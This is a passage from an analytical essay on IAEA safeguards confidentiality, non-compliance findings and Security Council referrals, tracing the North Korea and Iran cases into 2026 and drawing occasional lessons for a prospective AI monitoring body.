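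The safeguards agreements bind the agency as a whole. Under Article 5 of the IAEA's standard text, it must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information". Iran quoted the more detailed clauses of its own agreement in a letter of complaint, which the agency published as IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). They set three limits:

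- The agency may not publish any information it obtains in carrying out the agreement, or pass it to any state, organisation or person.
- As an exception, it may give specific information to the Board, and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as its duties require.
- The Board may decide to publish summarised information on nuclear material if the states directly concerned agree.

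The agreement also limits the agency to requesting the minimum information it needs, and Iran can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises for inspectors to read there. The additional protocol allows "managed access", in which the state and the agency arrange visits so that inspectors can do their work without spreading knowledge useful for making weapons or revealing commercial secrets.

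These rules keep the designs of enrichment plants from competitors and from governments that want a bomb. They also protect details of a plant's location and construction that could help an attacker, a danger Iran raised with the agency in 2005. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities 20 years later. Secrecy also helps inspectors, because a state that expects its information to leak will probably show them as little as it can.

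Governments that supply intelligence may also insist that the agency keep it from the public and even from other member states, because its release could reveal a technical capability or endanger an informant's life. But the accused state needs to see the evidence to answer it. Findlay thinks the Secretariat should release only intelligence it is reasonably confident is credible, with suitable caveats. That helps readers judge the evidence, but the accused state still can't see what the agency has withheld.

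Confidentiality might matter even more to a developer, because records of how quickly its research was advancing could also show competitors how to catch up.

### How the secrecy ends

At first, the Secretariat sent its reports on North Korea only to Board members. The Board saw satellite images of a North Korean site in a closed meeting in February 1993. Findlay counted at least twelve written reports that went to the Board alone. By 2015 only one, from July 2007, was public.

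In Iran's case, by contrast, the Board agreed in 2003, at the suggestion of the United States, to release the Director General's reports from the start, and by 2015 there were more than 50. This made it the first case that outsiders could follow in full through official documents. Iran objects that its safeguards agreement requires its consent for publication and allows only summaries. The clauses it quotes give this argument some support, at least for technical details such as quantities of material in grams. But if consent were always necessary, a state accused of hiding nuclear work could stop the public from seeing the reports about it.

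The rules for releasing most other documents are obscure. McIntosh and Burr, in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* (2015), found that the Board had decided in 1996 to open most of its papers after two years, but never published the decision and rarely followed it. Some records of Board meetings were open to researchers in American and British archives but closed in Vienna.

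Reports often leak before their official release. The Director General's report on Iran of 19 February 2015 had already reached the press when the Board released it on 4 March. According to a letter from Iran, published in an IAEA document, more than 1,000 people could open such reports on GovAtom, the agency's website for member governments, including some who had left their diplomatic posts. Iran wanted the agency to share the reports only with Board members. That restriction would probably not stop the leaks, because Iran had complained in 2005 that Western media were publishing reports restricted to the Board.

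A confidential safeguards report can leak within hours. On Friday 13 November 2026 the Secretariat sent member states a confidential report on Iran. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) was online by 10.24 that morning, Vienna time, and quoted its statement of concern about a plant that inspectors had never seen. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) also drew on the report, and described a letter in which Iran had reminded the agency to keep information about its nuclear programme confidential.

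Two days later, before the Board had met, an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman publicly accused the agency of issuing one-sided reports, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). When a case is this prominent, a confidential report to the Board is in effect a public statement, so if the Director General wants to give a state a chance to correct itself in private, he has to do so before he writes the report.

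### The case for settling matters quietly

Findlay accepts that the Secretariat should usually try first to resolve a problem informally and at a low level. A state that made an honest mistake can then correct it without the mistake going on its public record. Discretion also protects the agency when the mistake is its own. Inspectors once told Australia that it did not need to declare certain material. When later inspections found the material, the Secretariat considered listing it as an anomaly, and reconsidered only after Australia protested.

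A report to the Board does not have to be public. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the IAEA could no longer verify that fuel was not being diverted from one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. He made clear that he was not accusing either country of a breach. Both governments came under political pressure and agreed to additional safeguards. The IAEA described the problem in its public annual report for 1982 but named neither country.

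Discretion also gives a guilty state time to remove evidence. South Korean officials once told inspectors to wait a year before seeing a laboratory, and Carlson notes that evidence could have disappeared by then. Heinonen says the IAEA had suspected South Korea at least ten years before it acted, although other former safeguards staff dispute this.

### The Safeguards Implementation Report

The Secretariat also knows of many smaller failures that never become cases before the Board. It describes them in the Safeguards Implementation Report, which the Director General presents to the Board each June. The Board first requested such a report in 1974, at the urging of the United States, to see how well the safeguards system was working. The full text is restricted to member states and the Secretariat, but it has often leaked. Since 2000 the Board has usually published a short statement drawn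 from the report.

The leaked reports for 2013 and 2014 include details that the public statements leave out. Some states had delayed inspectors, restricted their work or refused environmental sampling. One refused short-notice access until it had held high-level talks with the agency. Several had not supplied early design information for new facilities, a failure for which the agency had repeatedly criticised Iran in public. The report named none of these states, even in its confidential pages, though an annex did give figures for late paperwork by country. In 2013, 48 states with additional protocols had yet to submit a total of 1,202 declarations.

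Findlay wants the IAEA to publish the whole report, with more detail on each state. He argues that the agency lacks the time and resources to press so many governments in private, and that naming them works. The report for 2012 named eight states with especially poor records of submitting declarations. After it leaked, five of them cleared their backlogs within a year. Greece submitted 16 overdue declarations, Ireland 15, Mexico 17, and Portugal and Uruguay 14 each.

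This is encouraging, but it concerns only paperwork. The five had little to lose by sending in their forms, while a government with a secret enrichment plant would have a great deal to lose by admitting inspectors. Publicity may also make the Secretariat more cautious. The report for 2014 no longer gave each country's percentage of late declarations, and Findlay suspects this was because of the earlier leak.

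Findlay also claims that facts such as late access or poor accounting do not "remotely" involve safeguards confidentiality. But the rule Iran quoted covers any information the agency obtains in carrying out the agreement. He is more convincing when he says that the leaks revealed no real secrets, although they probably embarrassed some governments. The Secretariat may agree with him about publication. According to McIntosh and Burr, Rockwood, the former legal adviser, told a conference in 2015 that the Secretariat had proposed releasing the report many times. The Board decides whether to release it, and Board members might find their own countries in the report.

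Publication would need some protection against unfair comparisons. Jamaica sent in all its declarations late and Denmark 42 per cent of them, but Denmark is responsible for Greenland, which has uranium. In Canada's view, an earlier report appeared to blame it for inspection targets missed because the IAEA was short of staff, though some IAEA officials say Canada was also at fault. Laercio Vinhas of Brazil, who chaired the Board in 2015, suggested warning states before the report named them so that they could respond.

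When the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, finds a "significant safety concern" in a state, it first posts the concern on a website that only its members can read. If the state has not resolved the problem after 90 days, the organisation makes it public and lets the state add its comments. An AI monitoring body could copy this arrangement but would probably need a shorter deadline. In the earlier example of a self-accelerating developer, the third successor took less than four months to build, so a 90-day wait would use up most of that time.

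## Finding and report together: North Korea

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council in the same resolution, less than a year after the country's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. North Korea had joined the NPT in December 1985, and the treaty gave it 18 months to conclude an agreement with the IAEA, so the agreement was nearly five years late. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997), an excerpt from Fischer's history of the agency, recounts that North Korea tried to set political conditions first. By the time the agreement took effect, many governments assumed that the country had used the delay to hide something.

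North Korea submitted its declaration on 4 May 1992. It listed a small reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, two much larger reactors under construction, and a "Radiochemical Laboratory". The laboratory was in fact a nearly finished reprocessing plant, a facility that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had run the plant only once, in 1990, to process damaged fuel rods from the small reactor. It showed the IAEA less than 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb.

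Blix visited that month and asked whether there had ever been a pilot plant. Officials told him their scientists had separated a few grams in an experiment in the 1970s and then gone straight to building the large plant.

### How the samples exposed the declaration

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the plant and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle purified plutonium. The plant's operators had to improvise a way to reach the most radioactive waste, and North Korean officials said that some of the operators received excessive doses of radiation.

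The analysis relied on isotopes, forms of an element that differ in mass. In a reactor, some of the uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in, some of this plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and plutonium-241. The proportions of these isotopes therefore show how heavily the reactor irradiated the fuel, and chemical separation does not change them.

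Inspectors can also use plutonium-241 to estimate when plutonium was purified. Half of it decays into another element, americium-241, in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. After *t* years, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1. In the summer of 1992, plutonium purified one year earlier would have contained about 5 americium atoms for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241. After two years the figure would have been 10, and after three years 16.

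The physicist David Albright wrote in *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) that wipes from the glove boxes pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

A second test compared the plutonium with the waste. If both came from the same fuel rods, the traces of plutonium in the waste should have had the same isotope proportions as the separated plutonium, but they did not. Blix told the Security Council in April 1993 that the plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). There had to be other waste that matched the declared plutonium and other plutonium that matched the declared waste, and inspectors had seen neither. The samples also indicated that the reactor had irradiated the fuel more heavily than North Korea claimed, so each rod would have contained more plutonium.

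*Analysis of Small Particles in Support of Big Decisions* (Heinonen, 2012) describes how the inspectors simulated North Korea's declared history, from the position of the rods in the reactor to the finished plutonium oxide, and compared it with samples from each step. The contradictions they found were more serious than the 60-gram discrepancy that the safeguards department had debated, because a weighing error could not explain them.

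North Korea answered that waste from its experiment in the 1970s had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes. North Korea also provided few operating records to support its account.

Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing, because the proportions of isotopes are the same in a gram as in a kilogram. They thought North Korea might have processed extra fuel from an older research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have removed more fuel from the Yongbyon reactor and separated several kilograms. Albright estimated that North Korea might have 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but he warned that such estimates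 could be too high because nobody wanted to underestimate the amount.

An AI monitoring body could similarly compare two records of the same work, such as a developer's list of computing jobs and the electricity its data centres used. A mismatch would suggest that the developer had left something out, but would not reveal what the missing computation was for.

### Two hidden waste sites

To find out how much plutonium North Korea had made, the IAEA looked for the waste from separating it. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste.

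Satellite images from the United States showed two likely places at Yongbyon. The first was a building near the reprocessing plant. IAEA officials had visited it in September 1992 and seen a single storey with military equipment inside. Older images showed a lower storey, which North Korea had since hidden by piling earth around it. They also showed trenches running towards the reprocessing plant. The second place was an outdoor site that looked much like a nuclear waste store near Baghdad. North Korea had covered it with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

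Blix first tried to get access without a confrontation. North Korea had earlier invited IAEA officials to visit any site, declared or not. At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November, Blix cited that invitation and asked to visit both places. The North Korean minister did not refuse outright, but he said it would not be "normal" to take samples. In January a senior IAEA team went to Pyongyang and also failed to gain access.

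North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The agency's team replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. This was a good answer, because even a government that distrusted American satellite images still had to explain the samples.

On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites. The IAEA had never before demanded one at an undeclared site.

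### From the closed meeting to the finding

The Board took up the dispute on 22 February. It met in closed session because the Secretariat's experts were going to present confidential safeguards information, including the satellite images. According to Findlay, the Board had never been shown US intelligence before. The North Korean ambassador saw the images too and called them fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had reservations about ordering a special inspection, but they did not force a vote. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) contains the resolutions and letters of the next five weeks:

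- 25 February: The Board decides without a vote that access to the two sites is "essential and urgent" and asks Blix to report back within a month.
- 10 March: North Korea replies that it cannot consider receiving inspectors for now. It cites "Team Spirit", a joint exercise by American and South Korean forces, and says that it is in a state of "semi-war".
- 12 March: North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT.
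- 18 March: The Board confirms, again without a vote, that the safeguards agreement remains in force. Withdrawal from the treaty requires three months' notice, and the agreement lasts as long as North Korea is a party.
- 19 March: Blix warns North Korea that he will have to report non-compliance if it does not grant access.
- 30 March: North Korea offers to consult on the safeguards agreement but refuses to discuss a special inspection.
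- 1 April: The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and votes to report it to the Security Council.

The Board had demanded access under paragraph 18 by calling it "essential and urgent", so North Korea's refusal was enough for a finding of non-compliance. In its resolution of 1 April, the Board also found, under paragraph 19, that the IAEA could not verify that no diversion had taken place.

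The Board decided to report both findings "as required by" Article XII.C of the Statute and "in accordance with" the safeguards agreement. The first phrase supports Carlson's view that the Board must report any non-compliance it finds. But Findlay suspects the Board cited both texts simply to protect itself, so the wording may not reflect a considered legal position.

The vote was 28 to 2, with China and Libya against and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstaining. The two earlier resolutions had passed without a vote. Governments that had let the Board demand access were less willing to accuse North Korea and involve the Security Council.

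### Why North Korea gave notice

North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal from the NPT 20 days before the Board reported it to the Council, so the report cannot have caused the decision, though the prospect of one may have contributed. In its statement of 12 March, North Korea accused the United States of planning to charge it with refusing the special inspection and then take the matter to the Council to impose "collective sanctions".

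The demand for a special inspection is a more likely cause. North Korea gave notice 15 days after the Board backed the demand, and in its statement it complained at length about the Board's resolution. Four days later its minister of atomic energy wrote that the resolution and the American nuclear threat had together led to the decision. Fischer considers the attempted inspection the main cause of the long dispute and calls the procedure "very confrontational".

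But North Korea also blamed the Team Spirit exercise, which it described as a rehearsal for nuclear war. The United States had suspended the exercise before IAEA inspections began and then resumed it while they were under way. North Korea may have truly feared the exercise, used it as an excuse, or both. The exercise does not fully explain North Korea's behaviour, because the country had been refusing access to the waste sites for weeks before it began.

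On 11 June 1993, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend it. North Korea agreed to normal inspections of the seven sites it had declared but still kept inspectors out of the two suspected waste sites. This suggests it objected less to inspections in general than to what samples from those two sites might reveal. The demand for a special inspection probably determined when North Korea gave notice, but a gentler request might not have worked better, since Blix had already spent more than two months asking for an informal visit.

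### The Security Council's response

In January 1992 the members of the UN Security Council promised to take "appropriate measures" if the IAEA notified them of any violations. North Korea was an early test of that promise. On 8 April 1993 the Council's president issued a statement saying that members were "concerned at the situation" and encouraging the IAEA to continue its consultations.

The Council took another month to agree on Resolution 825 (1993), which it adopted on 11 May with 13 votes in favour and China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution "called upon" North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement but imposed no penalty. Findlay attributes the weak verb to Chinese opposition, since other members would have preferred to demand compliance. China could have vetoed the resolution, so it probably would not have passed without the softer wording.

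### The second report and the Agreed Framework

The dispute became more dangerous in spring 1994, when North Korea shut down the Yongbyon reactor to replace its fuel. The old fuel gave the IAEA another way to check the declaration. North Korea claimed that nearly all of this fuel had been in the reactor since 1986. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions and measure how heavily the reactor had irradiated them. If North Korea had secretly replaced the original fuel, the measurements would probably show it.

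North Korea began unloading the fuel without the safeguards measures the IAEA had requested. It then let inspectors watch but not choose rods. It offered to let them take samples later from the storage pond, where they would no longer know which part of the reactor each rod had come from. IAEA officials had expected the unloading to take at least two months, but North Korea worked around the clock with a new machine and had removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. On 2 June the IAEA announced that it could no longer select the rods it needed. A developer that wanted to hide its AI research could destroy the evidence much faster by deleting computer logs.

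On 10 June the Board found that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance", reported it to the Council again and suspended most technical assistance to the country, which Albright values at about $250,000 a year. North Korea left the IAEA three days later. In this case the Board acted first, and its action probably prompted the exit. The practical loss was small, because the safeguards agreement depended on the NPT and not on IAEA membership. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and continued to watch the fuel.

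On 16 June the United States proposed to the Council sanctions that would gradually increase. North Korea repeated that it would regard sanctions as war, and China and Japan were reluctant to support them. The next day the former US president Jimmy Carter met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang. Kim offered to freeze the nuclear programme while his country negotiated with the United States, which then stopped pressing for sanctions.

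These talks led to the Agreed Framework, which the two governments signed in October 1994. North Korea would stop operating and building its reactors, close the reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them all. In return, the United States would organise the supply of two modern power reactors and provide fuel oil until they were ready. The new reactors would cost about $4 billion and were less suitable for making weapons material. The IAEA would verify the freeze. North Korea would not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until much of the work on the new reactors was complete, but it would have to do so before their main nuclear components arrived.

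Inspectors would therefore have to wait at least five years to see the two waste sites. In Fischer's view, the United States had decided that it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already made, as long as the country made no more. ElBaradei complained that the deal left North Korea in non-compliance by design. American critics said the deal rewarded North Korea for stopping something it should never have done, but Fischer notes that they had no credible alternative.

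The freeze achieved more than either report had. IAEA inspectors were at Yongbyon continuously from 1994, and the plutonium plants there stayed closed for eight years. The Council did little more than ask the IAEA to carry out the verification that the two governments had agreed on. But in a report for a Board meeting in January 2003, the IAEA said it still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

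### Withdrawal, a third report and the first test

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted having a secret uranium enrichment programme. Enrichment was a second route to a bomb, and the freeze at Yongbyon did not cover it. The Agreed Framework collapsed. North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and they were gone by the end of 31 December, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go*.

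On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, North Korea argued that it did not have to give another three months' notice because it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. By that reasoning, a state could suspend its withdrawal for almost ten years and then leave with one day's notice. If the argument was wrong, the withdrawal took effect in April at the latest. The IAEA did not rule on the question because it is not a party to the treaty, and it continued to treat the safeguards agreement as binding.

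On 12 February the Board found North Korea "further in non-compliance" and reported it to the Council for the third time. Findlay writes that the Council could not agree on what to do. It did not impose sanctions until after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, more than 13 years after the first report.

Five days after the test, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. It banned trade with North Korea in major weapons and in goods for its nuclear and missile programmes, and demanded that the country return to the NPT and accept IAEA safeguards. China, which had abstained in 1993, voted in favour. The Council was responding to the test, not to a new report from the IAEA. The agency is not responsible for detecting nuclear explosions, and the Board did not discuss the test until November.

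A new agreement brought inspectors back to Yongbyon in July 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since.

### North Korea in 2026

The IAEA still reports on North Korea every year, mainly from satellite images and published material. According to Financial News (2026), it sent its latest report to member states on 28 August 2026 and released it on 7 September, two days before the Board voted to report Iran. The IAEA had identified a second uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing satellite images with North Korean state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong Un. The trade publication ExchangeMonitor (2026) reports that the building has room for up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium.

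The agency also saw signs that an extension to another enrichment plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang, had started operating in January, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. North Korea still rejects the IAEA's authority.

The size of North Korea's arsenal is uncertain. In Seoul in April 2026, Grossi referred to an estimate of "a few dozen warheads", as quoted in The News' *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms*. He also described a rapid increase in activity at the Yongbyon reactor, where inspectors had tried to measure the fuel in 1994.

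The Council's sanctions remain in force, but the panel of experts that investigated violations closed at the end of April 2024. Russia had vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March, while China abstained. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team later that year. It publishes reports on sanctions violations but has no mandate from the Council.

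## Finding delayed: Iran from 2002 to 2015

An Iranian opposition group exposed two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, on 14 August 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance three years later, on 24 September 2005, and took more than four months after that to vote to report it to the Security Council, on 4 February 2006. In North Korea's case, the Board had both found non-compliance and reported it only five weeks after demanding access.

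Establishing the facts took up less than half of the delay. ElBaradei, then Director General, detailed Iran's breaches in a report on 10 November 2003, about 15 months after the sites became public. The Board made its finding 22 months later, based on the same report. In the meantime, France, Germany and the United Kingdom were trying to persuade Iran to give up uranium enrichment, and most of the Board wanted to let them try.

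### What inspectors knew by November 2003

The two sites alone did not prove a breach. When ElBaradei visited Iran in February 2003, officials acknowledged that Natanz was an enrichment plant and that Arak would produce heavy water, which some reactors need. Iran argued that under the older rule on design information, it did not yet have to tell the IAEA about Natanz. Heavy water is not nuclear material, so Iran's safeguards agreement did not require it to declare the Arak plant.

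The breaches concerned uranium that Iran had never declared. When inspectors asked to visit the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, Iran replied that they had no right to visit because no undeclared nuclear material was involved. Ford (2012) recounts in *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* that Iran delayed the visit and renovated the building, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The gas came from an undeclared 1991 shipment, and Iran had previously said that some of it had evaporated through leaky valves.

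Iran also admitted to secret experiments in separating plutonium and in using lasers to enrich uranium. Suppliers from at least four countries had helped with the laser work, according to *Iran and the IAEA*, a summary by the American research organisation NTI.

### One word in the Director General's report

The United States had wanted the Board to make a finding as early as June 2003. It pressed ElBaradei to use the word "non-compliance" in his reports because it believed the word would trigger a report to the Council. Findlay notes that Directors General had used the word in all previous cases. France, Germany and the United Kingdom did not want a finding while they were negotiating with Iran. According to Heinonen, some governments pressed the Secretariat to leave the word out.

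ElBaradei asked the IAEA's legal office whether he had to use the term "non-compliance". After studying the Statute, the various kinds of safeguards agreement and the earlier cases, the lawyers concluded that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance to the Board, and whether to call it that. They saw no difference in meaning between "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply". In his November report, ElBaradei wrote that Iran's concealment had resulted in "breaches of its obligation to comply" with its agreement.

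Findlay reports that he later explained that he avoided the word "so as not to prejudice the Board". But his milder word influenced the Board too. The Board also used "breaches" in its resolution of 26 November 2003 and made no finding.

ElBaradei's supporters say that he wanted to gain time for diplomacy and prevent a war. In his memoir, *The Age of Deception* (2011), ElBaradei recalls being "aghast" at the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, which the United States and Britain had justified with unproven claims about weapons. His fear of a war with Iran had some basis. John Bolton, the senior US official for arms control, wrote in his memoir that he wanted to "check the IAEA/UN box" and then do whatever else might be necessary to stop Iran from getting a bomb.

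The Board had avoided the word "non-compliance", so each side could describe the resolution as it liked. PBS (2003) reported that an Iranian spokesman called it proof of Iran's "transparency and truthfulness". Kenneth Brill, the US ambassador to the IAEA, said the Board had acknowledged Iran's past behaviour "as non-compliance".

### The sentence about "no evidence"

One sentence in the November report caused even more trouble. ElBaradei wrote that there was so far "no evidence" that Iran's undeclared material and activities "were related to a nuclear weapons programme". He added that, because of Iran's record of concealment, the agency would need time before it could conclude that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

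The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Questions U.N. Findings on Iran's Bid for Nuclear Arms* quotes Bolton calling the conclusion "simply impossible to believe". He also pointed out that Iran had kept its programme secret for 18 years. At the Board meeting, Brill argued that ElBaradei should have written "proof" instead of "evidence". ElBaradei dismissed this as "disingenuous", diplomats told The Washington Times (2003). In *Uncovering Nuclear Deception*, a review of the memoir, Adler quotes ElBaradei's reply to the charge that he had damaged the agency's credibility. ElBaradei wrote that if anyone had lost credibility through "careless use of the term evidence", it was the Americans and their allies over Iraq.

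Brill was right about the word "evidence", because secret enrichment and plutonium experiments are some evidence of a weapons programme, though they fall well short of proof. ElBaradei seems to have meant "proof". When Purvis asked him about Bolton's criticism in a Time magazine interview (*Interview with Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*), he answered that "so far we have no proof" and that "the jury is still out".

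In January 2003 he had told the Security Council in very similar words that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and he was right. But the inspectors had found a great deal in Iran, whereas they had found nothing in Iraq after following up every lead. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003.

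An AI monitoring body would have to be just as careful. If it wrote that it had "no evidence" of self-accelerating research at a developer, governments might assume it had examined all the records, even if the developer had shown it only a few.

### What the delay was meant to buy

The foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom went to Tehran on 21 October 2003, three weeks before ElBaradei's report. Iran promised them that it would cooperate fully with the IAEA, sign an additional protocol, act as if the protocol were already in force, and voluntarily suspend enrichment and reprocessing. In return, the Europeans took the view that the Board could settle the matter without a report to the Council, provided the Director General confirmed that Iran was keeping its promises.

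Jenkins, the British governor on the Board at the time, writes in his Arms Control Association article that the Board made a "conscious political decision" that November to endorse the Tehran agreement. Almost all its members were content with this.

The agreement did not define "suspension", and the ministers left that to the IAEA without consulting ElBaradei. The Europeans did not know that he had told the Iranians not to put uranium hexafluoride into centrifuges. A country could obey that rule and keep building centrifuges. A developer's promise to pause self-accelerating research would have the same weakness if it covered training new models but let the developer keep improving the tools that would later train them.

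In a 2012 case study on which Findlay relies heavily, Nima Gerami and Goldschmidt reconstructed the Board's decisions. They describe a serious split among Western governments in March 2004. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States wanted strong language against Iran, while the three European governments preferred milder wording so as "not to upset the applecart". According to ElBaradei, the Americans and the Iranians were pleased with the final text.

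The Tehran agreement did not last. In June 2004 the Board deplored Iran's incomplete cooperation, and Iran responded by making and testing centrifuges again. In September the Board said it would decide in November whether further steps were appropriate. Gerami and Goldschmidt read this as an implicit threat to make a finding of non-compliance.

Iran then made another agreement with the three European governments, the Paris Agreement, one day before ElBaradei circulated his next report. It defined the suspension much more carefully than before, to cover making and importing centrifuges and their parts, and assembling, installing, testing and operating centrifuges. Iran agreed on the condition that the Europeans would not support a report to the Council. The Board welcomed the agreement and again put off a finding. In the first half of 2005, ElBaradei gave the Board no written report on Iran,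 for the first time in two years.

The Europeans hoped that economic and political incentives would persuade Iran to give up enrichment permanently, but Iran wanted to keep it. In August 2005, soon after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's election as president, Iran restarted its plant for converting uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need. On 11 August the Board urged Iran to stop. When Iran refused, the talks broke down and the Europeans joined the United States in pushing for a report to the Security Council.

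### A finding in September, a report in February

The first European draft in September 2005 would have reported Iran to the Council immediately. China and Russia objected that the IAEA could still resolve the case itself, so the Europeans split the decision into two steps. The Board adopted the revised text by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela opposed and 12 members abstaining, including China and Russia.

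The resolution was published as IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). In its first paragraph, the Board found that Iran's breaches, as ElBaradei had described them in November 2003, constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. In the second, it found that Iran's record had raised questions for the Security Council. But in the third it postponed the required report, saying only that it would "address the timing and content" of that report. The Board also urged Iran to suspend enrichment again, ratify the additional protocol and give inspectors access to people, documents and some military workshops.

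The resolution's supporters wanted to use the unsent report as a threat. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, said Iran had another opportunity to address the IAEA's concerns. But the supporters could not attach a deadline. A US official told Kerr (*IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*) that the Europeans had tried to have ElBaradei report back by November, but dropped the idea because some Board members found it too provocative. The official also called it an "open legal question" how the Board would decide when to report.

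Ford, a former US official, argues that the IAEA violated its Statute for about two years by not reporting Iran, counting from when the agency first described the breaches. But the duty to report begins with the Board's own finding, and the Board made none before September 2005. On that reading, the report was a little over four months late.

The Board put off the report again in November, this time because Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran through a joint venture in Russia. The *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) describes both postponements as chances for Iran "to choose diplomacy over confrontation". On 3 January 2006 Iran told the IAEA that it would resume centrifuge research, and a few days later it removed the agency's seals from equipment at Natanz and two other sites.

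On 30 January the five permanent members of the Council and Germany reached a compromise. The Board would ask ElBaradei to report the case to the Council, but the Council would not act until after the Board's March meeting. The Board approved this on 4 February by 27 votes to 3, with Cuba, Syria and Venezuela against and 5 abstentions. The Board did not repeat the word "non-compliance" or name the relevant article of the Statute. Findlay thinks this awkward wording was all that the Board's politics would allow.

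Straw (2006), in *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Resolution on Iran*, called the vote a "significant improvement in the international consensus". The February vote tally shows that the whole net gain in votes in favour came from Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had abstained in September. Ten of the Board's 35 seats had also changed hands since then, but this had no net effect because five departing members had voted for the finding and five new ones voted for the report. The pause had given Russia time to try its own proposal, and Iran's decision to restart centrifuge work had made Iran harder to defend.

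### What Iran and the Council did next

Iran had warned the Board two days before the vote that it would end all its voluntary cooperation, and it carried out the threat immediately. It stopped applying the additional protocol and asked the IAEA to remove every camera and seal that the safeguards agreement did not require. The agency removed them on 12 February.

According to the Arms Control Association, Iran put uranium hexafluoride into a single centrifuge on 11 February and into a linked group of ten on 15 February. Iran had announced in January that it would resume this work, so the report did not cause it. But Iran stopped applying the additional protocol in direct response to the report.

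Ordinary inspections continued, and Iran stayed in the NPT. Findlay writes that by 2015 only Japan had received more inspections in recent years. But inspectors had lost much of their ability to look for secret sites. The Director General regularly reported that the IAEA could account for Iran's declared material but could not give "credible assurance" that it had no undeclared material. In 2010 Iran complained that this wording was unusual. Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, refused to change it.

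In February 2006 a US official described to the Arms Control Association how Washington hoped the Council would increase the pressure. The Council's president would first issue a statement, then the Council would make the IAEA's demands legally binding, and by mid- to late summer it would impose sanctions. The Council followed this order, though more slowly. Its president issued the statement on 29 March, and over the next four years the Council adopted six resolutions:

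| Resolution | For, against, abstaining | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14, 1, 0 | Ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing within a month |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15, 0, 0 | Banned supplies for sensitive nuclear and missile work, and froze the assets of listed people and companies |
| 1747, March 2007 | 15, 0, 0 | Banned Iranian arms exports and froze more assets |
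| 1803, March 2008 | 14, 0, 1 | Banned some officials from travelling and called for checks on Iranian banks and cargo |
| 1835, September 2008 | 15, 0, 0 | Repeated its demands without new sanctions |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12, 2, 1 | Banned sales of major weapons to Iran and work on missiles that could carry nuclear warheads |

China and Russia voted for all six resolutions. Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated their own deal with Iran to move some of its uranium abroad, voted against the last one.

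Iran did not suspend enrichment. By November 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly half of which were enriching uranium. It had more than seven tonnes of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 5 per cent, and almost 200 kilograms enriched to nearly 20 per cent, which would take much less further work to make usable in a weapon.

### Whether the delay helped Iran

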